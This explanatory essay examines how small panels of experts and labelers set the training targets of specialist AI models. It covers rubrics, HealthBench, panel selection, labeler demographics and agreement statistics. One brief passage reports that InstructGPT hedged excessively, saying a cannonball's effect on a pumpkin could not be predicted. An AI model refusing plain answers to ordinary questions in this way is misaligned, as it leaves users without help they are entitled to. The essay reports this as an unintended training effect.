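# Whose judgment a specialist model learns when a few experts write its targets

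## How a few experts' judgment becomes a model's target

A specialist model is an AI model trained or tuned for the work of one profession, such as medicine, law or finance. It usually starts as a general language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text, and learns its professional manner in a later stage of training. That stage needs a target, which is whatever the training pushes the model towards. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, but it can't check answers to most professional questions, so developers ask experts. The experts whose judgments set the target are called a panel, which may have a handful of members or a few hundred, while the finished model may answer millions of people. It is hard to tell from the model alone how much of its behaviour comes from the profession and how much from the particular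 people on the panel.

Suppose someone sends a health chatbot a photograph of their serious wound. One competent doctor would write a reply telling the person to go to hospital at once, which is correct and short enough for a frightened person to follow. Another would explain how to press on the wound and offer some comfort before sending the person to hospital. Both doctors could defend their answers to colleagues.

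A doctor who spent two months scoring a large Chinese internet company's health assistant describes the process in 第一财经's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026), a set of interviews whose title means roughly "The doctors who train large models can't go on". An answer that only told the user to go to hospital scored zero, the baseline. Answers that also offered first aid and comfort scored higher. Two people scored each conversation and had to agree on one verdict, which a team leader reviewed. The team leader also sent work back when the scorers gave full marks too often, so they looked for faults in answers they thought were good. The final score therefore mixed medical judgment with a company rule, and nobody reading it later could separate the two.

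A developer could try to avoid the choice by training on both doctors' answers. The model would then sometimes give one answer and sometimes the other, in proportions that depend on how many doctors of each opinion the developer happened to hire.

### The four forms of a target

The simplest target is a label, a category that an expert attaches to a case. The model assigns a probability to every category, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's label. The penalty falls from 1.61 at p = 0.2 to 0.11 at p = 0.9. The formula uses the expert's label and not the patient's actual disease, so a mistaken label affects training just as much as a correct one. The developer decides which labels the expert may use. A dermatologist with more than twenty years' experience told the same interviewers that a company sent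 her photographs with no other information and asked for a diagnosis. According to the summary in 虎嗅网's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026), another printing of the interviews, the company wanted only common diagnoses, to avoid disputes over rare ones.

A target can also be a full written answer. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same penalty to each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn, raising the probability of whatever the expert wrote next. The target therefore includes the expert's phrasing, order and length as well as the medical content, and it doesn't mark which parts mattered. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, tried a version of this on 3,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical test. The language model GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each question with a clinician's ideal answer and the scoring criteria in view, and the researchers fine-tuned a small model on the resulting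 9,000 examples. The small model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 questions kept out of training. This was a pilot with one small model, but the result is consistent with the worry that imitation teaches particular answers better than the standard behind them.

Experts can instead compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r, to fit the experts' choices. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that an expert prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so if A scores two points higher than B, the chance is about 88%. During reinforcement learning, the specialist model produces answers that no expert has seen, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In an early case from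 2022, developers relied on forty contractors to tune a version of GPT-3. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, recall the developers' own warning that the forty were "clearly not representative" of everyone the model would affect.

The fourth form is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), each question comes with criteria in ordinary language, each worth a whole number of points. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a reward function combines these marks into a single number. In the simplest version, that number is the points earned divided by the points available.

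In the wound example, the points each doctor assigns determine which answer scores higher. The doctor who favours the longer answer might give 5 points for first aid, 5 for sending the person to hospital and 2 for comfort. The short answer would then earn 5 of 12 points, or 0.42, and the longer one all 12, or 1. The other doctor might give 8 points for sending the person to hospital and 4 for keeping to a single instruction. The short answer would then earn 1 and the longer one 0.67.

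Many developers feed such scores into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In a group of just these two answers, the first doctor's rubric gives the longer one +1 and the short one −1, and the second doctor's rubric reverses the signs. Because of the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be the same even if the second doctor preferred the short answer by only a hundredth of a point. A slight preference among the experts can therefore change the model as much as a strong one.

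### HealthBench, a rubric built for testing

According to National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench, a test with 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. The physicians came from 26 specialties and between them had practiced in 60 countries. They helped define what the test would measure and wrote rubrics for the individual conversations, with a total of 48,562 distinct criteria, or about ten per conversation. The criteria fall under seven themes, including emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty, and score qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication.

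HealthBench scores each new model with an automated judge, GPT-4.1, a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human rater. To check whether its verdicts resembled those of physicians, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on a sample, which Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) later reanalysed in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The sample contains 60,896 decisions by 186 of the 262 physicians, each on whether one response met one criterion. Most cases had verdicts from two physicians. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, though they split on 22.5% of cases. For those cases, the dataset keeps every verdict rather than a single settled one.

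All of those decisions concern 34 "consensus criteria", which recur across many conversations. Tens of thousands of other criteria each belong to a single conversation, and the comparison doesn't measure how well GPT-4.1 applies them or whether a second physician would have wanted them in the rubric.

OpenAI built HealthBench to evaluate models, but its rubrics can also grade a model thousands of times during training. Lyu and colleagues' pilot had already turned part of HealthBench into training material.

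### Rubrics as the reward

Lyu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, used doctors' rubrics as the training reward in their main system. They took 7,034 medical questions that real users had asked chatbots, each with two competing answers, and recruited 111 physicians. Surgery and internal medicine were the most common specialties. Three physicians voted on each pair of answers. They agreed unanimously on 55.2% of pairs, and the majority decided the rest.

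GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. Its instructions included the question, both answers and which answer the doctors preferred, but not the vote count, so it could not tell a two-to-one split from a unanimous verdict. One physician proposed changes to the draft and a second audited them. If the two disagreed, the rubric went through review again, up to three times. About three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round. During training, another language model, Qwen3-32B, applied the finished rubrics. The researchers picked it after testing it against another automated judge, GPT-4.1, whose verdicts it matched on 87.6% of criteria.

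Training on these rubrics raised a small model's score on the hard portion of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%, but training on the drafts alone, before any physician edited them, raised it to 21.2%. The doctors' edits made a larger difference on the full HealthBench, raising the score from 46.9% to 51.0%, while the unedited drafts did better on a separate test of medical safety and ethics (85.3% against 81.7%). The doctors chose between answers and corrected a list that GPT-5.1 had mostly supplied, so calling the results "doctors' rubrics" overstates their part. They also worked fast. The paper reports 632 hours of physician time at $24 an hour, which is a little over five minutes per question, split between at least two doctors.

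Lyu and colleagues then extended the doctors' influence to another 16,872 questions without having a doctor review each one. They condensed recurring patterns in the rubrics into 119 principles, which physicians helped refine, and GPT-5.1 used these to write rubrics for the new questions. The small model's score on the hard portion rose again, to 27.2%.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite users' questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades under four headings, which became the criteria of a rubric. The rubric gives a weight of 0.35 to preserving what the user wanted to know; 0.25 to naming the right people, dates or terms; 0.25 to being specific; and 0.15 to being a clean,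 searchable query. A language model scores each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and the weighted total is combined with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. Training covered 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, so the experts' grades on about 100 examples helped determine the scores of more than 600,000.

When the automatic measure was the only graded reward, the trained model put a document containing the answer among the top three results for 71.94% of questions, almost the same as without rewriting (71.91%). Adding the rubric raised this to as much as 74.00%, a modest gain that came from the experts' criteria. The test used general-knowledge questions and a general-purpose rubric, so it does not yet show whether the gain holds in finance.

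Before training, Bansal and colleagues checked that the judge's scores tracked the experts' own grades. This check can reveal a rubric that misrepresents its panel's judgment, but not whether a second panel would have weighted specificity above intent. The researchers do not report how many experts took part. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that a small group's blind spots can spread into the trained model, and they advise validating the rubric again whenever the panel changes.

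Because experts are expensive, they are writing less of the target themselves. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), three language models propose criteria for a medical question, a fourth keeps only those that all three support, and two medical experts then rate the results. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses reusable rubrics instead of a new one for every question, and reports that the resulting models are competitive with those trained on rubrics that people wrote for each case. In such systems, experts mostly approve or compare criteria that they did not think of.

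### Who does the work

Developers often leave the recruiting to specialist firms. Most of the recent coverage has been about Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that sells training data to AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI system interviews Mercor's applicants and that staff review the interviews. Those hired use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at tasks such as writing a financial memo or a legal brief. Mercor said that it took on 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. By August 2026 it was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $133 each per day, but rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for civil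 rights attorneys, nearly seventeen times what Lyu and colleagues paid their physicians.

The people who write a target may know little about its use. An investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), followed a writer who joined several hundred others on a Mercor project. They invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed what made it ideal. Other workers later reviewed the results. Managers called the customer "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or what it was for. The client had presumably decided on a purpose, but she had to write her criteria without knowing it.

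### The reference standard and the truth

The panel's answers become the reference standard, which developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. This standard is commonly called "ground truth", which makes it sound more certain than it is. Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct every such standard by choosing the sources, the categories and whose reading counts, and that other reasonable choices would have produced a different one.

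A clear example is a dataset of mushrooms that researchers have used for decades to test classification programs. Its labels come from a field guide published by the Audubon Society, an American conservation organisation. The guide's experts classed each mushroom as edible, poisonous or of unknown edibility. Whoever prepared the data moved the unknown mushrooms into the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones they were. This is sensible caution for someone deciding what to eat, but it introduces an error of unknown size for someone studying which features go with toxins. A program that scores 100% on this dataset has learned both the experts' knowledge and the caution, and the score can't be used to separate the two. Collecting more mushrooms under the same rule would not help, because the new labels would also combine the unknown and poisonous classes.

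Changing the categories can also change how accurate a model appears. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that sorted images of the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. Merging the types into five and retraining the model raised accuracy to 92%. Which figure matters to a mission planner choosing a landing site depends on whether the planner needs the distinctions that the second version dropped.

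A toxicologist could find out whether a mushroom is poisonous, whatever the dataset calls it. It is harder to test which of the two answers about the wound is better. A trial could compare outcomes for people who received each answer, but someone would first have to decide how much weight to give to keeping a patient calm and how much to getting them to hospital faster.

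## What the experts' verdict is supposed to represent, and who gets to give it

Nobody can look up which reply to the wounded person was better, so a developer who trains a model on doctors' preferences needs some other reason to follow them. The developer may want the doctors to apply the company's own standard to more cases than its staff have time for. It may think that the doctors know something its staff don't. Or it may think that the choice belongs to people outside the company, whatever its staff would prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls these roles extension, evidence and authority. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers call these people annotators or labelers. Coyne writes about general chatbots, but the same roles apply to a panel of doctors or lawyers, and each leads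 to different decisions about which experts to hire and what to do when they disagree.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, labelers stand in for the designers. A good labeler gives the answer the designers would have given, so it makes sense to hire people who agree with them and drop people who don't. The designers can ask labelers which answer best fits company policy, and check the replies against gold-standard labels, which are the designers' own earlier verdicts on the same cases. If two labelers disagree, at least one has misread the designers, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to remove the mistake. The designers can also overrule any verdict they dislike, because its only purpose was to match their own.

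The scoring of the Chinese health assistant came close to this, because the team leader could send back a full score even when the doctors thought the answer deserved it.

In the evidence role, a labeler's verdict gives the designers a reason to change their minds. When the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a dose is toxic, the developer should hire people who know the subject and ask them what they believe to be true. Agreement among them supports their answer, since people who separately track the same fact should reach the same conclusion. Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. With nine such doctors, it is right 98% of the time. But if all nine learned the same outdated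 dose from the same textbook, their mistakes are not independent, and their shared answer is no more reliable than one doctor's.

The evidence may instead concern what a community thinks, such as whether patients find a phrase insulting. A medical degree doesn't help much with this, so the developer needs either a representative sample of patients or people who are unusually good at predicting what patients will say. If 60% of patients find the phrase insulting, the developer should record 60%, because a majority vote would discard the other 40%. Disagreement is part of the finding, so the developer shouldn't treat low agreement among these labelers as a sign of poor work.

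In the authority role, which is the least familiar, labelers can settle a question because of who they are, without having to show that their answer is correct. Coyne says they have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed to follow their decisions. They then work as a kind of "mini-legislature", and the developer can ask them directly whether the model should be able to produce a certain answer. A 51 to 49 split is a legitimate result, so agreement among the labelers doesn't measure how well they did their work. How to combine their votes becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but a minority that loses every vote may have a claim to extra weight. Coyne's main example from existing research is jury learning, which lets a developer choose whose votes count.

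Hardly any expert panel meets the first condition, because doctors are not a representative sample of the people who will use a health model. A medical board gets its authority over how doctors practise from the law, and a company doesn't acquire that authority by hiring a hundred doctors.

The second condition is also hard to meet. Coyne considers the objection that labelers can't have authority over a developer they answer to, and replies that governments create independent agencies and then leave them alone. The comparison seems weak for contract workers. Members of an independent agency usually have some protection if they decide against the government, but a company can stop sending work to a contractor whose verdicts it dislikes.

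### Mixtures that defeat themselves

Coyne argues that a developer can't get some combinations of these benefits from the same panel. Authority and extension are inconsistent because a developer can't claim that its labelers speak for the public if it removed the ones who disagreed with its staff. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because a labeler can't match both the designers and the facts where the two differ.

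An important exception is when the designers simply want the model to get the medicine right. They should then choose doctors for their accuracy, and accept the doctors' answer when it contradicts their own. Most developers of specialist models would presumably say they want this, but how they treat a doctor who disagrees with them is better evidence of whether they do.

A verdict can more easily serve as both evidence and authority. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

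Instructions can also cause confusion. If a developer asks for the more "helpful" answer without saying whose idea of helpfulness it means, some labelers will guess at company policy, others will use their own judgment, and others will imagine the average user. The training data will mix all three. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests it may partly explain why labelers so often disagree. The writer on the Mercor project didn't know her client's name or purpose, so she could hardly have extended the client's judgment even if the client wanted that.

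Developers can also misattribute their own judgments to experts when they describe a model to the public. A company could advertise that physicians set the standard for its model, even though its own staff chose the physicians, dropped the dissenters and decided how much each criterion counted. If the model then harmed a patient, the physicians would appear to share responsibility for decisions the company made.

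### One answer that needs three kinds of judgment

Suppose an 80-year-old man with arthritis asks a health chatbot what he can take to sleep through the night. In a cheerful, chatty tone, the chatbot tells him not to take more than four grams of paracetamol a day. It then advises him against a stronger painkiller, which would probably let him sleep but make him more likely to fall. A doctor who gives this answer a single score from 1 to 7 is judging the dose, the tone and the trade-off together, but Coyne's roles suggest a different panel for each.

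| Part of the answer | Role | Whom to ask | What to ask | What a split vote suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose limit | Evidence about a fact | Pharmacists and doctors who treat older people | Is this limit safe for him? | Someone is wrong, or the question leaves out something important |
| The cheerful tone | Extension, perhaps with evidence about users | People who know the company's style, or a sample of older patients | Does this fit our style? Would you find it patronising? | Labelers misread the style, or patients have different tastes |
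| Advice against the stronger drug | Authority, or extension | A representative group of people who might face the choice, or the company's staff | How much risk of falling is a good night's sleep worth? | People want different things |

The first two rows follow Coyne's recommendations. He treats the accuracy of a drug dose as a matter of fact about which designers know no more than their labelers. He leaves style mainly to the company, because it owns the product and has a reputation to protect. The third row applies his general rule that evidence is the wrong role for a verdict when reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard can settle the matter.

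Four grams is a common maximum daily dose for adults, but some doctors set a lower one for people who are frail or very light. Two pharmacists could disagree because only one of them pictured a frail patient. In that case, it would be better to rewrite the question so that it describes the patient than to count votes.

The trade-off is harder because part of it is medical. Doctors can estimate how often the stronger drug leads to a fall and how bad the falls are, but they can't know from their training how much this man minds lying awake. If they score the whole answer, they give evidence about the falls but also decide for him how much his sleep matters, probably without noticing. Many doctors would prefer that the model explain both risks and let him choose, but the roles leave out that option. A developer would still have to decide that this is the better kind of answer, but would no longer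 need a panel to weigh his sleep against the risk of falling.

Coyne recommends dividing the labelers' work this way, with a separate process for each quality the developer wants. He accepts that this costs more and leaves open how to weigh the separate results against one another. Rubrics make the division easier because they already split the grading into criteria. Pharmacists could write the criterion about the dose and patients the one about tone. But someone would still have to decide how many points each criterion is worth, and in the wound example the points alone decided which answer won. Coyne replies that the same question applies to these weights, namely whether they should come from the designers, from evidence or from people with authority.

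### Who the labelers have been

The best-documented panels date from 2022, and their members were generalist contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the group of about forty people who helped OpenAI turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. Candidates flagged offensive or otherwise sensitive text and ranked the model's answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers also scored each candidate's written replies to sensitive requests and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. They set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

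Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. With so few replies, one person accounts for about five percentage points, and the half who didn't answer may have differed from those who did.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic chose its labelers. Anthropic began with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read these workers' conversations with the model and kept those whose writing was varied and sophisticated, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They then added workers from Upwork. The resulting "select" group had about 30 members, half from each site, but the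 15 or so from Mechanical Turk usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. A larger general pool of workers mainly tried to provoke the model into harmful answers.

| Group | Survey replies | Under 35 | University degree | White | 65 or older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | 19 | 74% | 89% | 32% | 0% |
| Anthropic, select workers | 28 | 46% | 71% | 68% | 0% |
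| Anthropic, general workers | 115 | 25% | 64% | 82% | 2% |

OpenAI's and Google's panels differed a great deal in age and ethnicity, as did panels within one company, though hardly anyone in them was old. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 21 people who had judged summaries for OpenAI two years earlier, and found them more likely to be White and American. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the workers who helped train a Google chatbot, and attributes this to how the company recruited. The makeup of these panels seems to have depended largely on the choice of recruiting site.

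Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the labelers', because they wrote the guidelines and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told labelers to put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same people could prefer different answers at different stages.

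The researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had instructed labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

Coyne classifies the OpenAI project as extension because the researchers chose people who agreed with them. He also thinks the project slightly defeated its own purpose. The researchers wanted to use labelers as evidence of what offends different groups, but tested them against the researchers' own sense of what is offensive. He classifies the Anthropic project as evidence because Bai and colleagues let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and did not remove them for disagreeing. But the researchers discussed hard cases with the select group on Slack, and Coyne thinks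 this diluted the workers' independent judgment, perhaps unavoidably.

The researchers did not expect the Anthropic workers to check facts thoroughly, and the workers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. Conscientious people can be good judges of which answer sounds more helpful without being good judges of which is true. This is the main reason for hiring professionals instead.

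### How selecting for agreement produces agreement

Suppose a company tests candidate doctors on 100 questions. All competent doctors give the same answer to 60 of them. On the other 40, the profession divides into two schools of equal size, which always give opposite answers. Two doctors drawn at random will agree on all 100 questions if they belong to the same school and on 60 if they don't, so they will agree on 80 on average.

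Suppose the company's own medical staff belong to the first school, and the company hires only candidates who match the staff on at least 75 questions. Everyone from the first school passes with 100, and everyone from the second fails with 60. The company could then truthfully report that its experts agree on every question, although the profession is as divided as before. The effect would be weaker in practice, because real doctors make mistakes and don't divide so neatly into schools.

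The company could avoid this by testing candidates only on the 60 settled questions. Careless or unqualified people would still fail, competent candidates from both schools would pass, and the panel's agreement on the full set would stay at 80%. Whether a screening test measures competence or conformity therefore depends on which questions go into it. OpenAI's test for InstructGPT used text that was sexual, violent, political or otherwise likely to upset people, and reasonable people disagree about much of that material.

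Screening labelers for agreement with experts is a common way to control quality. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of RLHF, describes keeping only labelers who agree closely with experts. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention a "super group" that another team formed in the same way. This gives the experts' views more influence than their own labels would. If the experts share a leaning, screening favors ordinary labelers who share it, and hundreds of people may then appear to confirm it.

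Dismissing workers with low agreement scores can also remove some of the people who bring in the most difficult cases. Bai and colleagues tried having their workers review one another's conversations. As the conversations became more sophisticated, it became harder to choose between the model's answers, so workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Bai and colleagues didn't dismiss workers on this basis. Average agreement between researchers and workers was only about 63%, where guessing between two answers would give 50%.

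For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers from the same two suppliers without giving them the screening test. The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%, a difference larger than the reported margins of error. So choosing people who agreed with the researchers did not produce a group that agreed more among themselves. Perhaps people chosen for their alertness to sensitive content notice more things to disagree about, but this is a guess. Selection can still skew a panel's judgments without raising its agreement score, so a modest score does not prove that the selection was neutral.

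Ouyang and colleagues used the unscreened group to check whether the model had merely learned its own labelers' tastes. This group also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. In a second check, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups and trained a reward model on four of them. The model predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers whose choices it had trained on. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so about seven-eighths of the model's improvement over guessing carried over to new people.

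That is good evidence that the model didn't copy individual quirks, but it doesn't address a leaning that the groups shared. All five groups had passed the same screening and could ask the same researchers questions, so any habit they had in common would carry over perfectly and count as success. The unscreened group is a better test, but it came from the same suppliers. The researchers also couldn't find many disagreements in the training data itself because, to save money, they had most comparisons judged by only one person each.

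### Whose opinions the models came to resemble

If labelers' views pass into a model, the model might resemble some groups of people more than others. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing how nine models and 60 groups of Americans answered 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. The models are now long out of date, but later studies have reused the method.

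For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the percentages of people who chose each one. Their score is 1 − W/(N − 1), averaged over the questions, where N is the number of answers on the scale and W is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move to match the people's. Suppose the scale has four answers, the public divides evenly between the first two, and the model always picks the first. Half of its answers must move one step, so W is 0.5 and the score is 0.83. A model that always picked the fourth answer would score 0.17.

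Models trained only to predict internet text gave answers closest to the opinions of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of OpenAI's feedback-tuned models were closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. This difference seems to come from the labelers. Santurkar and colleagues note that it fits the InstructGPT survey of labelers, most of whom were young and had degrees. None of those surveyed were over 65, and the models represented older people poorly.

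Text-davinci-003, which was tuned on human feedback, matched both liberals and very conservative people less well than davinci, an untuned OpenAI model. The score fell from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals and from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative people. The tuned model ended up relatively closer to liberals because it lost less ground with them. The match worsened mainly because the tuned model usually gave more than 99% of its probability to a single answer, while real liberals disagree with one another. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with 99% probability, which is more like a caricature of a Democrat than a sample of Democrats. A specialist model would make the same mistake if it presented a view held by 60% of doctors as what doctors think.

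These results don't establish who the labelers were. Santurkar and colleagues warn against drawing that inference, because OpenAI had not published who worked on its commercial models. The InstructGPT survey didn't cover income, and only about one in six respondents was American, so it can't directly explain a resemblance to wealthy Americans. AI21 Labs had also tuned a model on human feedback, but that model behaved much like the untuned ones. The shift must therefore depend on how a particular company did its tuning, which could mean its labelers, its instructions or its choice of questions.

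*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) extends earlier comparisons of models' and people's opinions to the countries in the World Values Survey, to different languages and to changes over time. It recounts an earlier finding that translating survey questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring Claude's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. If that holds for medical questions, a model's answers wouldn't move closer to Turkish doctors' views merely because a patient wrote in Turkish.

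Some newer models show smaller gaps within the United States. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), which uses the same poll questions, Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 out of 100 for people aged 18 to 29 and 92.1 for people over 65. A much smaller model, OLMo 2, scored 68.9 and 62.1. Claude 3.5's score varied more by education, from 88.8 for people who hadn't finished high school to 93.7 for people with some college education. The models in this test stated percentages in words, so a high score may show that a model can describe what Americans think, but the model could still favour one group's view when someone asks it for advice.

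### How much a labeler's background predicts

Groups of annotators also differ in the labels they give. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) examined comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each judged by about ten people. Native speakers of English called 23.2% of comments aggressive, and non-native speakers 16.1%. Women did so more often than men (21.4% against 17.7%), and people over 30 more often than younger people (20.9% against 17.8%). When the researchers tested all the traits together, age, language and, in most cases, gender had statistically significant effects, but education did not.

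For this test they needed correct labels. None existed, so they used the majority's verdict and counted anyone who often disagreed with it as biased. This makes sense if aggression is a fact that most people perceive correctly. But if it depends on what a community finds aggressive, the minority's judgments were part of the correct answer, and the method treated them as errors.

Even the largest of these gaps is little help in predicting one person's judgments. If you know only whether a labeler is a native speaker, your best guess about how they will judge a randomly chosen comment is "not aggressive" either way. Liu and colleagues model a person's tendency as the overall average, plus an effect for each group they belong to, plus an individual remainder. A developer who hired one woman over 30 to represent women over 30 would get labels that mostly reflect her individual remainder.

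The size of the panel determines which of these parts matters more. Suppose the personal remainders are typically 10 percentage points in either direction. Averaging partly cancels them, shrinking them to 10 divided by the square root of the number of members, which is 5 points for a panel of four and 1 point for a panel of a hundred. But a 7-point difference between groups doesn't shrink at all if every member comes from the same group. The result from four labelers therefore depends heavily on which four people they are. Hiring a hundred from the same source would mostly remove the personal quirks but keep whatever the hundred have in common.

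### From crowdworkers to experts

The arithmetic applies to experts too, but the groups that matter may be different. Judging Wikipedia comments takes a feel for English, and whether someone was a native speaker made the largest difference to how often they objected. By the same reasoning, a doctor's age or sex may matter less to a medical label than where they trained, which guidelines their country follows, what they specialise in and who employs them. For example, an emergency doctor sees the wounds that turned out to be serious, while a family doctor sees many that healed without trouble. In law, the country alone can determine the answer. English law recognises no general duty to negotiate in good faith but German law does, so an English and a German lawyer can correctly give opposite answers.

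Studies of crowdworkers can't show how large these professional effects are. Long training might make experts more alike than members of the general public are. It might also make schools of thought disagree more consistently. In either case, a survey like the one for InstructGPT would miss the traits that matter most. A panel could match the population in age, sex and ethnicity even if all its members trained at the same hospital.

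Outsiders can seldom check this for the models that people use most. For *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to review the public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The documents mostly described the form of the labeling task, such as whether people compared answers or edited them. They gave little information about how companies chose and trained the labelers, or how the labelers' backgrounds might affect the data. They often didn't make clear who had decided the model's aims, and they rarely explained what should happen when two aims conflict. Chalkidis found recent documents less open than earlier ones, which helps explain why two panels from 2022 are still the standard examples.

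Developers have published somewhat more about particular expert panels, but often only as totals, which can mislead. HealthBench's 262 physicians worked across 60 countries, but they could have been spread evenly, or 200 could have worked in one country and the rest in the other 59. To tell whether a panel extended a company's judgment or supplied evidence, an outsider would also need to know how many experts the company turned away or dropped, and whether those experts had disagreed with its staff.

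## What agreement statistics measure and what they miss

A developer that publishes little about its experts may still report how often they agreed. The simplest measure is raw agreement (Po), the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 chatbot answers and pass or fail each one. They agree on passing 70 and failing 10, and disagree on the other 20, with each doctor passing 10 that the other fails. Their raw agreement is 0.80.

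The doctors would agree on many answers even if they never read them. Each passes 80 of the 100. If they gave out those passes at random, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. This is their expected agreement, or Pe. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, is the share of the remaining distance that the doctors actually cover:

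kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. Correcting for chance matters most when raters give one verdict much more often than the others. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, Carletta (1996) describes two people who sort cases into two categories and both choose the same category 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of cases by chance, so a pair who agreed on 90% would be doing slightly worse than that.

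### Other ways to count agreement

If one of the doctors is instead more lenient, and passes all 20 split answers while her colleague fails them, raw agreement is still 0.80. But she now passes 90 answers and he passes 70, so expected agreement falls to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Kappa therefore rises to 0.41, even though their disagreement has become more systematic.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject Cohen's kappa partly because it can give a higher score, for the same observed agreement, to raters who differ in how often they use each label. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, see some sense in this, because a recommendation to buy a stock is more trustworthy from an optimistic analyst and a pessimistic one than from two optimists. But to test whether other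 raters would reproduce a set of labels, they recommend a statistic that calculates expected agreement from all the raters' labels pooled together.

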